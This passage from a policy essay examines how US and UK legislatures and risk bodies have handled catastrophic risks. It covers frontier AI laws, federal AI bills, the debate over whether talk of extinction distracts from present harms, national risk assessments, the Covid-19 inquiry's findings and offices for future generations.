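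Federal politics may also have affected what states worked on. In December 2025, President Trump ordered officials to challenge state AI laws that he considered too burdensome, but the order listed child safety and data centres among the subjects to be left to the states. State legislators were busy with both in 2026. Brennen thinks the order may have contributed to this but says both subjects would have attracted a lot of attention anyway.

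### AI bills in Congress

Members of Congress have also proposed many narrow AI bills. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker August 2026* (2026) lists bills on fraudulent advertising, digital impersonation and unauthorised copies of performers. Bullis's *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (2026) reports that the two chambers had dozens of AI bills by September 2026.

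Few federal AI bills have become law. Members of the 2023–24 Congress introduced more than 150, but Congress enacted none, according to Aipolis' *A Framework for Federal AI Policy*. The main success since then has been the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which targets intimate images published without consent, including deepfakes. Loeb & Loeb's *States Forging Ahead With New AI Laws Despite Federal Opposition* (2026) notes that no other federal AI bill had won such overwhelming support. Congress also put rules on military and intelligence uses of AI into the annual defence act, as it had done in 2022 with a definition of catastrophic risk.

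In the summer of 2026, House committees approved 11 AI bills, including one that would require developers of advanced AI to report incidents and undergo outside audits. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 had reached the floor by mid-September. Bills on everyday harms and bills on catastrophic risk were stuck at the same stage, so one kind displacing the other does not easily explain the delay.

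These trackers sort bills by technology or use. They don't record how many legislators raised extinction, superintelligence or loss of control in hearings or speeches. A study of Swedish newspapers, described below, comes closer to recording how many politicians raise these topics.

### Laws aimed at catastrophic AI risk

California enacted the first US law on frontier models, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, the year before. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who report dangers.

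New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December with amendments that brought it closer to California's law, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which adds yearly outside audits. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require them.

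The European Union's AI Act also places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold for a frontier model (10²⁶). The European rules can therefore cover smaller models.

| Law | Main duties | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Outside audit | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
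| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework | 15 days | No | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish and follow a safety framework | 72 hours | No | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Publish a safety framework | 72 hours | Yearly, from 2028 | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Test models, assess and reduce systemic risks, secure models against theft | Without undue delay | Not routinely | August 2025 |

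New York's law applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Tech Jacks Solutions gives the same revenue threshold for Illinois.

These laws define "catastrophic" much more broadly than most writing about global catastrophes does. California's definition covers serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage, according to prorevnews' *States take on AI with their own new laws* (2025), so a chemical attack on one railway station could qualify. But the law also addresses loss of control, in which a model evades the control of its developer or user.

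These laws contain much less technical detail than the nuclear rule that limited fuel tubes to 2,200°F. Each developer writes its own framework and must follow it. An inspector can check whether the company did so, but has no official limit on how dangerous a model may be. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That argument is reasonable while experts still disagree about how to measure dangerous abilities. But under this approach, a company with a weak framework can comply with the law and still release a dangerous model.

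CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes that governments that differ on most AI policy have converged on published frameworks. The rules are still changing. In 2026, EU negotiators reached a political agreement to simplify parts of the AI Act before most of it was due to take effect in August, according to Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026).

### Three proposals in Congress

The leading federal proposals go well beyond published frameworks. They began with the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Trahan also sponsored the new pandemic preparedness renewal. The draft would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Seven weeks after the draft, on 23 July 2026, the two introduced its section on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act,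 with four cosponsors from both parties. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls this pace fast for Congress on any subject.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals that Congress had by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

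| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| Main control | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government safety standards, and liability for unintended harm to others |
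| Form | Revised bill, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor | Introduced in the Senate | Discussion draft |

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of these proposals with formal support from both parties, though Maloy is its sole Republican supporter. It is also the first to deal directly with AI systems that improve themselves. It would let the government limit how quickly a developer's models gain new abilities and require a set level of human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem because the technology is advancing so quickly.

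None of the three is likely to become law in its present form. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next one.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics argue that legislators should pay less attention to AI catastrophes because the subject draws attention away from people whom AI is already harming. They include the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and the editors of the journal *Nature*. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the argument as follows:

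1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - It increases hype and investment.
   - It lets technology executives dominate debates about policy while they argue for regulating themselves.
   - It helps companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
   - It leads politicians to propose laws about future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harm that AI does today.
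3. Therefore, it distracts from the harm that AI does today.

The argument is valid, but Swoboda and colleagues dispute both premises. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains this better than talk of extinction does. They accept that executives have a lot of influence, but point out that tobacco and energy executives had it too, and usually played down the risks of their products. They also find little evidence that AI companies consistently steer discussion towards future dangers, and a company that did so might end up with more regulation.

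Only the claim about politicians' proposals can be tested against legislative records. Swoboda and colleagues cite Newsom, who signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 but vetoed SB 1047. That example is now outdated because he signed SB 53 a year later. However, states enacted 67 laws on deepfakes and two on frontier models in 2025, which still supports their conclusion.

The second premise is that attention to one danger reduces attention to another. Swoboda and colleagues argue that this isn't always true, citing earlier work which found that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew as concern about extinction rose. They concede that there are some trade-offs. For example, removing biased or toxic material from training data might do a lot about present harms but little about existential risk. One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter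 calling for a pause in AI development, so the paper isn't neutral, though readers can check its reasoning.

Swoboda and colleagues do not consider a stronger argument that catastrophic AI risk distracts legislators from the present harms of AI. Staff expertise is scarce, so the same aide may have to cover chatbots, hiring software and frontier models. Time that aide spends on catastrophic risk could come directly out of work on present harms.

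### The complaint in reverse

Other writers think that critics dismiss extinction too easily. The philosopher Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that doing so breaks a basic rule of risk management. His argument can be laid out like this:

1. The worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.
2. Human extinction would be about as bad as a disaster can be.
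3. Leading AI scientists consider the chance of extinction from AI far from tiny.
4. Therefore, people who want to set the risk aside need very strong evidence that those scientists are wrong.

Price suggests commercial aviation as a crude benchmark for the acceptable risk of extinction from AI. There are about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident per 10 million flights, and he thinks the chance of extinction should be no higher than that. He also cites the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about the cold. Managers had aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of one in 100,000 launches, while engineers put the actual risk nearer one in 100.

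The first premise could lead to fanaticism, which is also a problem for estimates of what to spend on extinction risk. Price accepts that this is a problem for tiny probabilities, which is why his argument relies on the third premise. Critics such as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell reject that premise and consider extinction very unlikely and speculative. But Price's argument requires only enough uncertainty that nobody can confidently rule out the worried scientists' view.

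Price's conclusion implies that a legislature shouldn't ignore the risk of extinction, but not that legislators spend too much time on present harms. How many hearings extinction risk deserves, and whether it should get more than deepfakes do, depends on how much harm a hearing or a law would prevent in each case. Price wants people to work on both kinds of risk, and thinks the quarrel between the two camps is the real distraction.

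### Evidence on distraction

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract the public from present harms in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three survey experiments, 10,800 people saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern.

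This is good evidence that people don't have a fixed amount of worry to divide between AI risks, at least over the length of a survey. It is weaker evidence about legislatures, because a committee that holds one hearing can't use the same slot for another.

Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, studied opinion articles in Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023. Of the 318 that mentioned AI, they kept the 74 that were really about it. Three researchers read these to see whether risk was part of the main argument. Thirty-one articles dealt with short-term risks, such as unreliable facial recognition, and 11 dealt with long-term or hypothetical risks, including extinction. In the other 32, risk was not part of the main argument.

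After the release of ChatGPT, articles on short-term risk increased sharply and those on long-term risk more modestly. This is some evidence against the idea that talk of extinction crowds out attention to present harms, but the study can't rule out some crowding out. ChatGPT increased interest in everything about AI, and there might have been even more articles about present harms without the talk of extinction.

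Politicians wrote 14 of the 74 articles, of which three focused on short-term risk and none on long-term risk. Most of their articles discussed AI without making risk the main subject, so a preoccupation with extinction does not explain why Swedish politicians neglected present harms. Academics wrote eight of the 11 articles on long-term risk, and two more were co-written by authors from industry and academia. The sample is small and ends before most of the laws described above.

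American states are a rough test of whether legislatures can address both detailed legislation and long-term catastrophic risk. By the end of 2025, California had taken 38 major actions on AI, more than any other state, followed by Texas with 16 and Illinois and New York with 15 each, according to MultiState.ai. Three of these four states now have frontier laws. California and New York were also the first to regulate companion chatbots, in the same year that they enacted their frontier laws. California passed further bills on chatbots and digital replicas in 2026, according to *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026), written for a technology trade association.

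These large states' legislatures have more staff than most, so they might have done even more about present harms without the frontier bills. But legislatures that have worked on catastrophic AI risk have generally also been active on present harms, which counts against a strong version of either complaint.

### Which explanations fit AI?

Legislators may have passed so many laws on deepfakes and chatbots because they mostly respond to complaints. The victims know they have been harmed, their families can testify, and a legislator can name the person a bill is meant to protect, while nobody can yet complain of harm from a superintelligent AI.

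Frontier laws are harder to explain this way. California had no disaster to respond to, so a focusing event in the usual sense can't explain why it acted. AI differs from many rare threats because people can watch it improve. ChatGPT gave legislators personal experience of the technology, and prominent AI scientists then warned publicly that its successors could be dangerous. The comet that hit Jupiter in 1994 similarly made the threat from asteroids easier to see.

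Something comparable happened in April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift in the policy debate afterwards, especially among Trump administration officials who had dismissed concerns about AI and national security for months. The government later restricted or delayed the release of some advanced models. But the laws in California and New York came several months before Mythos, so it can't have prompted them.

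The theory of institutional friction fits the difference between the states and Congress fairly well. Members of Congress introduced many AI bills for years with little result, then put forward three ambitious frontier proposals within months of Mythos. Friction is weakest when members are only proposing bills, so rising pressure should affect proposals first. Congress hasn't passed any of the three. The states that enacted frontier laws were all under Democratic control, so the laws' sponsors had fewer opponents to win over.

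The spread of these laws also fits the finding that the first law on a subject is the hardest to pass. California succeeded on its second attempt, with a narrower bill. New York then moved its bill closer to California's, and Illinois added audits to a model that two states had already adopted. The laws also added little cost, since many of the companies had already promised to publish safety frameworks. This fits the earlier evidence that elections aren't much of an obstacle to cheap preventive measures.

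Organised interests appear to have affected the content of the laws more than whether they passed. One industry group spent at least $300,000 fighting AI regulation in New York in 2025, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. The state ended up with a weaker law than its legislature had first approved. Companies that say they want regulation can also try to shape it. Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill in 2026. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

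A shortage of legislative time explains less about how legislatures have divided their attention. The main dispute in Washington has been over whether federal law should override state law, and more floor time wouldn't have settled it. The Senate rejected a proposed moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, and the three-year block on state laws was one of the most disputed parts of the Great American AI Act. Time may matter more if Congress agrees on a bill, because it would then have to fund and oversee a new regulator every year.

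## What have official risk assessments and risk commissions changed?

Legislators who lack the time or expertise to study catastrophic risks can order someone else to do it, as Congress did in 2022 with the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act. Until then, nobody had assessed these risks together for the whole US government, according to a Breaking Defense article about the bill. The UK has made national risk assessments since at least 2008, so there is more evidence of what they achieve. A parliamentary committee and a public inquiry have examined how well the British assessments worked.

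### How the American law works

Senator Rob Portman, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 June 2022 with another Republican and two Democrats. A committee sent an amended version to the full Senate on 13 December, according to the U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022). Ten days later it became law as a small part of the annual defence act, just as the asteroid mandate of 2005 had passed as part of a larger bill.

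The law is weaker than the bill the four senators first proposed:

| | Bill as introduced | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Who is in charge | The president, with a new committee of agencies | The homeland security secretary and the head of the disaster agency FEMA |
| Assessment of the risks | Within a year | Within a year, then every ten years |
| Forecast of whether risk will rise or fall | 30 years ahead | 10 years ahead |
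| Strategy for protecting civilians | Within a year | No deadline |
| Report on keeping the government running after a catastrophe | Within 180 days of the assessment | None |

The law names six kinds of threat, from severe pandemics to emerging technologies. The U.S. Code sets out what the department and FEMA must do about them:

1. Send an assessment to four congressional committees by 23 December 2023, and another every ten years.
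2. Add an annex to each of the federal government's main emergency plans, with a strategy for looking after civilians in a catastrophe. This has no deadline.
3. Test the strategy in a national exercise within a year of adding the annex.
4. Report to Congress within a year of the exercise.
5. Recommend further action and any new legal powers that agencies need. This has no deadline either.

The deadlines for the exercise and the final report depend on the annex, as notes in the U.S. Code show. If the department never writes the annex, the exercise never falls due. The department would be neglecting its duty, but it would not have missed a specific date. The asteroid mandate, by contrast, gave NASA a fixed year and a percentage to reach.

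The law also concentrates on coping with a catastrophe. It rightly requires the strategy to assume that power, water, communications and hospitals may have failed, that state governments may barely function, and that the armed forces can't do much to help. It requires no equivalent strategy for preventing a catastrophe, and it gives the secretary no new authority except to coordinate the work.

### What the assessment found

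The department gave the assessment to a research centre run by RAND. For *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) searched research databases for unclassified studies of the six threats and summarised them. For emerging technologies, they covered AI separately and treated synthetic biology as a source of pandemics. RAND announced the report in the newsletter *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (31 October 2024), about ten months after the legal deadline for an assessment.

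| Threat | Likelihood | Quality of evidence | Risk over the next decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervolcanoes | A supereruption about every 15,000 years | Clear that they happen, weaker on when, where and global effects | Same or lower |
| Asteroids and comets | 300 metres across: every 100,000 years. 3 kilometres: every 10 million years | Geological record and astronomical observations | Same or lower |
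| Climate change | Under 1% for warming above 4°C | Good for temperatures in the near term, weaker for later decades and tipping points | Rising |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century range from negligible to over 80% | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones | Rising |
| Pandemics | No single figure | Strong for natural pandemics, little for laboratory accidents or engineered pathogens | Rising |
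| AI | Deeply uncertain | Little data or rigorous modelling | Apparently rising, by an unknown amount |

The assessment quantifies natural threats best, and those are the threats that aren't growing. This limits how much it can help legislators set priorities. They can work out that a supereruption has about a 0.2% chance of occurring in the next 30 years, but they can't compare that with the chance of an AI catastrophe or an engineered pandemic.

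Congress had asked for expert estimates of the total risk over 30 years. The assessment's summary gives no such estimate, and a section of the report explains why it doesn't focus on probabilities. That seems defensible, because estimates for nuclear war alone run from almost nothing to more than 80%, and a total would mostly depend on which expert's estimates it relied on.

The assessment is more useful as a list of options. These include early detection and deflection for asteroids, and pausing AI development until safety protocols exist. It lists no credible way to prevent a supereruption, so governments can only issue warnings, evacuate people and help survivors.

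Willis and colleagues recommend writing plans and strategies for a risk when there is adequate evidence about it. On its own, that advice would leave AI and engineered pathogens until last, though both may be getting more dangerous. Willis and colleagues partly address this problem by also recommending federally funded research on these risks and ways of planning for uncertainty that research can't remove.

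### What followed in Washington

It isn't publicly clear whether the department has met any of the later duties. The requirement for an annex was still in force on 22 September 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Enhanced Catastrophic Incident Annex*. Some federal emergency plans are secret, according to FEMA's website, so part of the work could be secret too. But the exercise would involve many agencies, and the reports have to go to Congress, so it would be surprising to find no public information at all if the work were well advanced.

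The Trump administration and some members of Congress have also been reviewing FEMA's role and considering reforms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA’s Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents*. While its role is under review, FEMA has little reason to prioritize an annex with no set date.

The next assessment isn't due until December 2033. A ten-year gap is fine for supervolcanoes but far too long for AI. The 2024 assessment predates the first frontier AI laws and the Mythos model. The department could update it sooner, but the law doesn't require it to.

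### How a national risk register ranks threats

The UK government publishes a national risk register, a list of serious threats based on a longer classified assessment. The latest edition, the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July 2026 and has 95 entries, including floods, terrorist attacks and failures of the water supply.

The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains the scoring. The entry for a pandemic, risk 56, works like this:

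1. Officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", meaning the worst plausible version of the event once they have excluded highly unlikely extremes. Here a previously unknown pathogen makes up to half the population ill.
2. They estimate the chance of that scenario over the next five years, or two years for deliberate attacks. For the pandemic they chose 5–25%, which scores 4 out of 5.
3. They judge the harm on seven dimensions, including human welfare, the economy and essential services. The most severe consequences determine the score, which for the pandemic is 5, or "catastrophic".
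4. They plot the two scores on a grid.

A chance of 5–25% over five years is about 1–6% a year. The low end matches the rough estimate that a pandemic as bad as COVID-19 happens once a century.

The grid is good for comparing fairly common emergencies, but it loses information at both extremes. A failure of the drinking water supply is in the same square as the pandemic. Impact scores stop at 5, so a disaster that killed most of the population could score no higher than either.

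The grid's lowest likelihood band, scored 1, covers everything below 0.2%. It would include both a supereruption, which has about a 0.03% chance of happening in five years on the RAND figures, and the impact of a three-kilometre asteroid, which is about 670 times less likely.

This matters because expected loss depends on the size of the loss as well as its probability. Suppose one event has a 10% chance of killing 10,000 people, and another has a 0.1% chance of killing about 33 million, half the UK population. The expected deaths are 1,000 and 33,000. If both events count as catastrophic, they get the same impact score, but the first gets a much higher likelihood score. A reader would probably give the first event higher priority, although the second has 33 times as many expected deaths.

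Switzerland's civil protection office keeps more of this information. It plots each hazard's estimated frequency against its total damage in Swiss francs, so a reader can roughly multiply the two. Someone still has to estimate both numbers, which is hardest for threats that have never happened.

### Why some threats never get an entry

The "reasonable worst case" excludes highly unlikely extremes by definition, so some of the most extreme threats are never scored, though they may account for most of the expected loss. A pandemic that kills 1% of those infected is plausible enough to include, but one that kills 30% might not be, even if the two need different preparations. The UK Health Security Agency's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026), which looks five years ahead, takes a similar approach.

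Officials can also leave a threat off the register because they know too little about it. An internal guide released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) lists "not enough evidence to be able to assess it", apparently as one of the grounds for leaving a risk out. This is sensible for a planning document, since officials can't plan for a scenario they can't describe. But it means that a threat could be missing from the register either because the risk is low or because there is too little evidence.

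The UK government classes AI as a "chronic" risk, a long-term problem like climate change, and assesses it by a separate method. The register covers AI mainly as something that could worsen other events, such as cyber attacks. The chronic category suits gradual harms, but it fits poorly with a sudden loss of control over an AI system, which would be an acute emergency.

The public register also has gaps for security reasons. It includes a nuclear miscalculation that doesn't involve the UK or its allies, but according to the guide, the government doesn't publish or individually list some highly sensitive subjects. Members of Parliament who relied on the published register would therefore know less about the danger of nuclear war than about risks such as heavy snow.

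### A Lords committee on extreme risks

In October 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, the House of Lords appointed a temporary committee to examine how the government assessed and planned for national hazards. Its members included the astronomer Martin Rees and two former defence secretaries. The committee heard from 85 witnesses in 29 sessions, according to CSIC, an infrastructure research centre at Cambridge. It published its report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, in December 2021.

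The committee found the system deficient and too inflexible for the most serious risks. It criticised the government for assessing risks centrally and in secret, according to UK Parliament's *Pandemic has exposed UK is vulnerable to variety of extreme risks*. It also wanted the government to better anticipate and prepare for a range of scenarios, including ones the country had never experienced. Its recommendations covered risk assessment, planning and the role of society outside government.

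In the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), ministers agreed with the "spirit" of the report. CSIC called the response very positive, though a government can agree with a report's spirit without accepting any of its recommendations.

The Lords didn't debate the report until 12 January 2023, more than 13 months after publication. The committee's chair, Lord Arbuthnot, recalled that he had been told that other governments considered the British assessment a "gold standard", and that a coronavirus pandemic might kill up to 100 people (House of Lords, 2023). By the time of the debate, 211,000 had died. Another speaker asked when the government would publish its revised register and when a promised training academy would open (House of Lords, *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate*, 2023).

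Both eventually happened. The register came out in August 2023 and was based directly on the classified assessment, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023). The academy now trains people in emergency management. The committee could not check on either change because it ceased to exist on the day it published its report. Finland's Committee for the Future, by contrast, is permanent.

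### Planning for the wrong pandemic

The UK's public inquiry into COVID-19 had much stronger powers than the Lords committee, because it could compel people to hand over documents. Its *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) concluded that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic".

Pandemics had been near the top of the British list for years. The trouble lay in the two scenarios that officials used:

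| 2019 assessment | Deaths | People ill or injured |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic influenza | 820,000 | 32.8 million |
| Any other new infectious disease | 200 | 2,000 |

Officials had assumed that only influenza could cause a pandemic, but they hadn't underestimated how bad one could be. COVID-19 had killed more than 225,000 people in the UK by June 2023, a toll well within the influenza scenario.

The figure of 200 came from the 2003 outbreak of SARS, which was also caused by a coronavirus. Expert advisers had said in 2013 that a new disease was likely to emerge, but that they couldn't estimate its likelihood or impact more precisely. The health department needed a number and used SARS as its only model. So the experts' statement that they didn't know became an official estimate that few people would die. This is a serious danger of any method that requires a score in every box.

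The influenza plan was also based on the assumption that a pandemic would spread whatever the government did. It covered treating the sick and managing the dead, but included little on stopping transmission. Officials had assumed that contact tracing would contain the smaller outbreak, but never considered what tracing would require on the scale of a pandemic.

Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told the prime minister in 2013 that the assessment did too little to encourage prevention. He raised the concern twice more in 2014 and told the inquiry that he had begun to sound repetitive.

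Hallett also found that assessments from 2008 to 2019 gave false assurance by repeatedly stating that the health department had a national plan for SARS. The inquiry asked for the plan but never received it, and she isn't satisfied that it existed. A minister or an MP who read those assessments would have had no reason to ask further questions.

Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning unit from 2016 to 2020, said that using several pandemic scenarios would have taken too many resources. This constraint resembles legislators' shortage of time. A unit with a small staff and a long list of hazards will tend to plan for only one scenario for each hazard, which can miss the event that happens.

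### How much weight should likelihood get?

Hallett and the Royal Academy of Engineering, which reviewed the assessment in 2021, agree that planners should give less weight to likelihood and more to how bad an event would be and whether the country could cope. Nobody can estimate the likelihood of many rare events well, and a low score becomes an excuse to do nothing.

This is good advice for deciding what to examine, but it isn't enough to decide what to fund. People can describe an almost unlimited number of terrible events, and a government that ignored probability would have no reason to prefer pandemic vaccines to asteroid shelters. Hallett accepts that preparedness has proper limits. Her experts told her that nobody could reasonably expect the UK to be fully prepared for an unknown disease on the scale of COVID-19.

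A practical compromise is to prepare for what different disasters have in common. The 2026 guide describes this approach, which relies on stockpiles and response teams that would help whatever the cause. However, general preparation does little to stop a specific threat. Stockpiled food would help after a nuclear war or a supereruption, but it wouldn't make either less likely.

### What the British government did next

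Hallett made ten recommendations in July 2024 and gave the four governments of the UK six months to respond. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a progress report published two years later, allows a comparison for several of them:

| Recommendation | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Assess a wider range of scenarios | Under review, with changes from 2027 |
| Hold a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years | Done once, with the largest such exercise in UK history |
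| Publish the lessons within three months of an exercise | Due in winter 2026, at least eight months after the exercise |
| Stop putting a single department in charge of preparing for whole-system emergencies | Lead departments remain, with a stronger role for the Cabinet Office |
| Create an independent statutory body on preparedness | A pilot of independent panels convened by the Cabinet Office |

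After the inquiry, the government also broadened its pandemic scenario to cover all five routes by which a disease can spread, and it published a new pandemic strategy in March 2026. Officials have been slower to change who is responsible and how they assess risk. The engineers first recommended using multiple scenarios in September 2021, so that change will have taken more than five years.

New legislation has come even more slowly. Ministers have asked for views on a review of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the main law on emergencies. The Cabinet Office report mostly describes strategies, guidance and exercises. The funding it lists includes up to £2.5 million over about two and a half years for voluntary organisations in England.

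Putting the same three questions to each body gives these answers:

| Body | Usable assessment? | Debate in the legislature? | Money or law afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US assessment | Yes for natural threats, much less for AI and engineered pathogens | The law requires delivery to four committees, but no hearing or vote | None clearly due to it |
| UK risk register | Yes for familiar emergencies, poor for extremes | The Lords debated the system in 2023 | Departments plan from it, but it doesn't set budgets |
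| Lords committee | It reviewed the method and didn't rank threats itself | Yes, after 13 months | Small administrative changes |
| Covid-19 Inquiry | A detailed account of what failed | Hallett wants governments to report to their legislatures every three years | An exercise and a strategy, with a review of the law under way |

It is hard to say how much credit any of the British bodies deserves. The Lords committee, the engineers and the inquiry made similar criticisms within three years, all after a disaster that would have prompted changes anyway. The more generic pandemic scenario, for example, appeared in the 2022 assessment, two years before Hallett reported.

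### Is an assessment worth having if nobody acts on it?

Defenders of these exercises can fairly reply that quick action is the wrong test. Attention to rare threats tends to come in bursts, and legislators in a hurry use whatever analysis is already available. An assessment that sat unread for five years could still determine what goes into a bill in the sixth. A $5 million assessment would pay for itself if it made Congress 0.1 percentage points more likely to adopt a programme whose benefits exceeded its costs by $5 billion.

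Assessments also create a record. Hallett could show how British planning went wrong because officials had written down 820,000 deaths in one place and 200 in another. Without those figures, ministers could more easily have called COVID-19 unforeseeable, as some witnesses tried to do anyway. Assessments can also direct research money by showing where the evidence is poor, as RAND recommended for AI and engineered pathogens.

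The British case shows that a neglected assessment can do harm, contrary to what this reply assumes. The UK's reputation for good risk assessment encouraged people to believe the country was well prepared, and the SARS figure gave them a reason not to look further. In Wales, the government's risk scores implied that its ability to handle a pandemic had improved. The Welsh government's most senior official later told the inquiry that the scores should have been higher and had probably given "some inappropriate assurance".

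The American assessment is less likely to mislead in this way, because it states how strong its evidence is and avoids precise figures where there is little to support them. This makes it harder to use in a budget debate but safer to consult years later, since a legislator who reads it in 2030 will be able to see which parts were guesses.

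## What have offices and committees for future generations achieved?

The Lords committee on extreme risks was temporary, so it couldn't press ministers to act on its report. Some countries have tried more lasting bodies. One is a guardian of future generations, an independent public office whose job is to represent future people in current decisions. Another is a parliamentary committee for the future, in which sitting members study long-term questions.

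In *Institutional Proxy Representatives of Future Generations*, Rose (2024) searched the world's liberal democracies and found 25 public bodies that had represented future generations at some point since 1993, 16 of which still existed. Nine of the 25 were independent guardians. The others were groups of politicians or officials, or councils with seats for businesses, unions and environmental groups. Only four ever had the power to make politicians deal with their advice, for example by delaying a bill or demanding written reasons for rejecting a recommendation.

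### Five designs

Rose and Hoffmann (2026), in *Democratic Governance for the Future*, an atlas from the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, describe five bodies with very different powers:

| Body | Strongest power | Staff | Yearly budget | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's commissioner, 2001–06 | Delaying a bill while he studied it | Up to 4 | About €400,000 | Vacant from 2006, abolished in 2010 |
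| Hungary's ombudsman, 2008–11 | Suspending harmful official measures, challenging laws in court | 35 | Just under €1 million | Now a deputy under another commissioner |
| Wales's commissioner, since 2016 | Requiring a published answer to recommendations | 27 | About €1.9 million, plus project money | Active |
| Malta's guardian, since 2012 | Requesting information | A secretary | €70,000 | Active, after a gap in 2015–16 |
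| Finland's Committee for the Future, since 1993 | Proposing resolutions that bind the government if parliament passes them | 4 | €70,000 for research, plus salaries | Active, permanent since 2000 |

The Israeli commissioner, a former judge called Shlomo Shoham, had the most direct influence on a legislature's timetable. His power worked like this:

1. The Knesset, Israel's parliament, sent him every bill that wasn't legally confidential.
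2. He told the Speaker which bills would clearly affect future generations.
3. The chair of the relevant committee had to invite him to its debates, where he presented a written assessment.
4. He decided how long he needed to prepare that assessment, and so how long the bill would wait.

A delay was most damaging when a bill affected the budget and had a deadline. Shortage of time usually keeps long-term matters off the agenda, but it gave the commissioner, Shoham, leverage. He rarely used it, because the Knesset could change the law that established his office by a simple majority and he didn't want to antagonise its members. He did informally threaten a delay to speed up a law that brought disabled children into ordinary schools.

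Shoham's office worked on 273 issues and started 166 legislative initiatives, including amendments to existing laws. Ninety-three of the initiatives succeeded, which is a lot for a staff of four, although some might have passed anyway. When his five-year term ended, nobody replaced him. The reasons given were money, and conflict between elected members and appointed experts over how much power the office should have.

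Hungary's ombudsman worked mainly through complaints and legal investigations. In its first 18 months, the office handled 422 complaints from citizens, opened 271 investigations and took part in 81 consultations on draft laws. It stopped a planning change in Budapest that would have increased pollution and secured state money for databases of agricultural genes. Parliament had created the post almost unanimously in 2007, but only after a compromise narrowed its remit from justice between generations to the environment.

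In late 2011 Viktor Orbán's coalition, which held two-thirds of the seats in parliament, placed Hungary's ombudsman for future generations under the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights. The ombudsman's formal responsibilities stayed much the same, but he now needed the commissioner's agreement to carry them out. Sándor Fülöp, the first ombudsman, resigned the following year.

The Welsh commissioner deals mostly with administration and has little direct effect on how legislators spend their time. The Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015 requires 56 public bodies, including government departments, to set long-term objectives and take reasonable steps to meet them. The commissioner can review what a body is doing and make recommendations. The body must follow them or publish its reasons for doing something else. The commissioner can't delay a decision or take a body to court.

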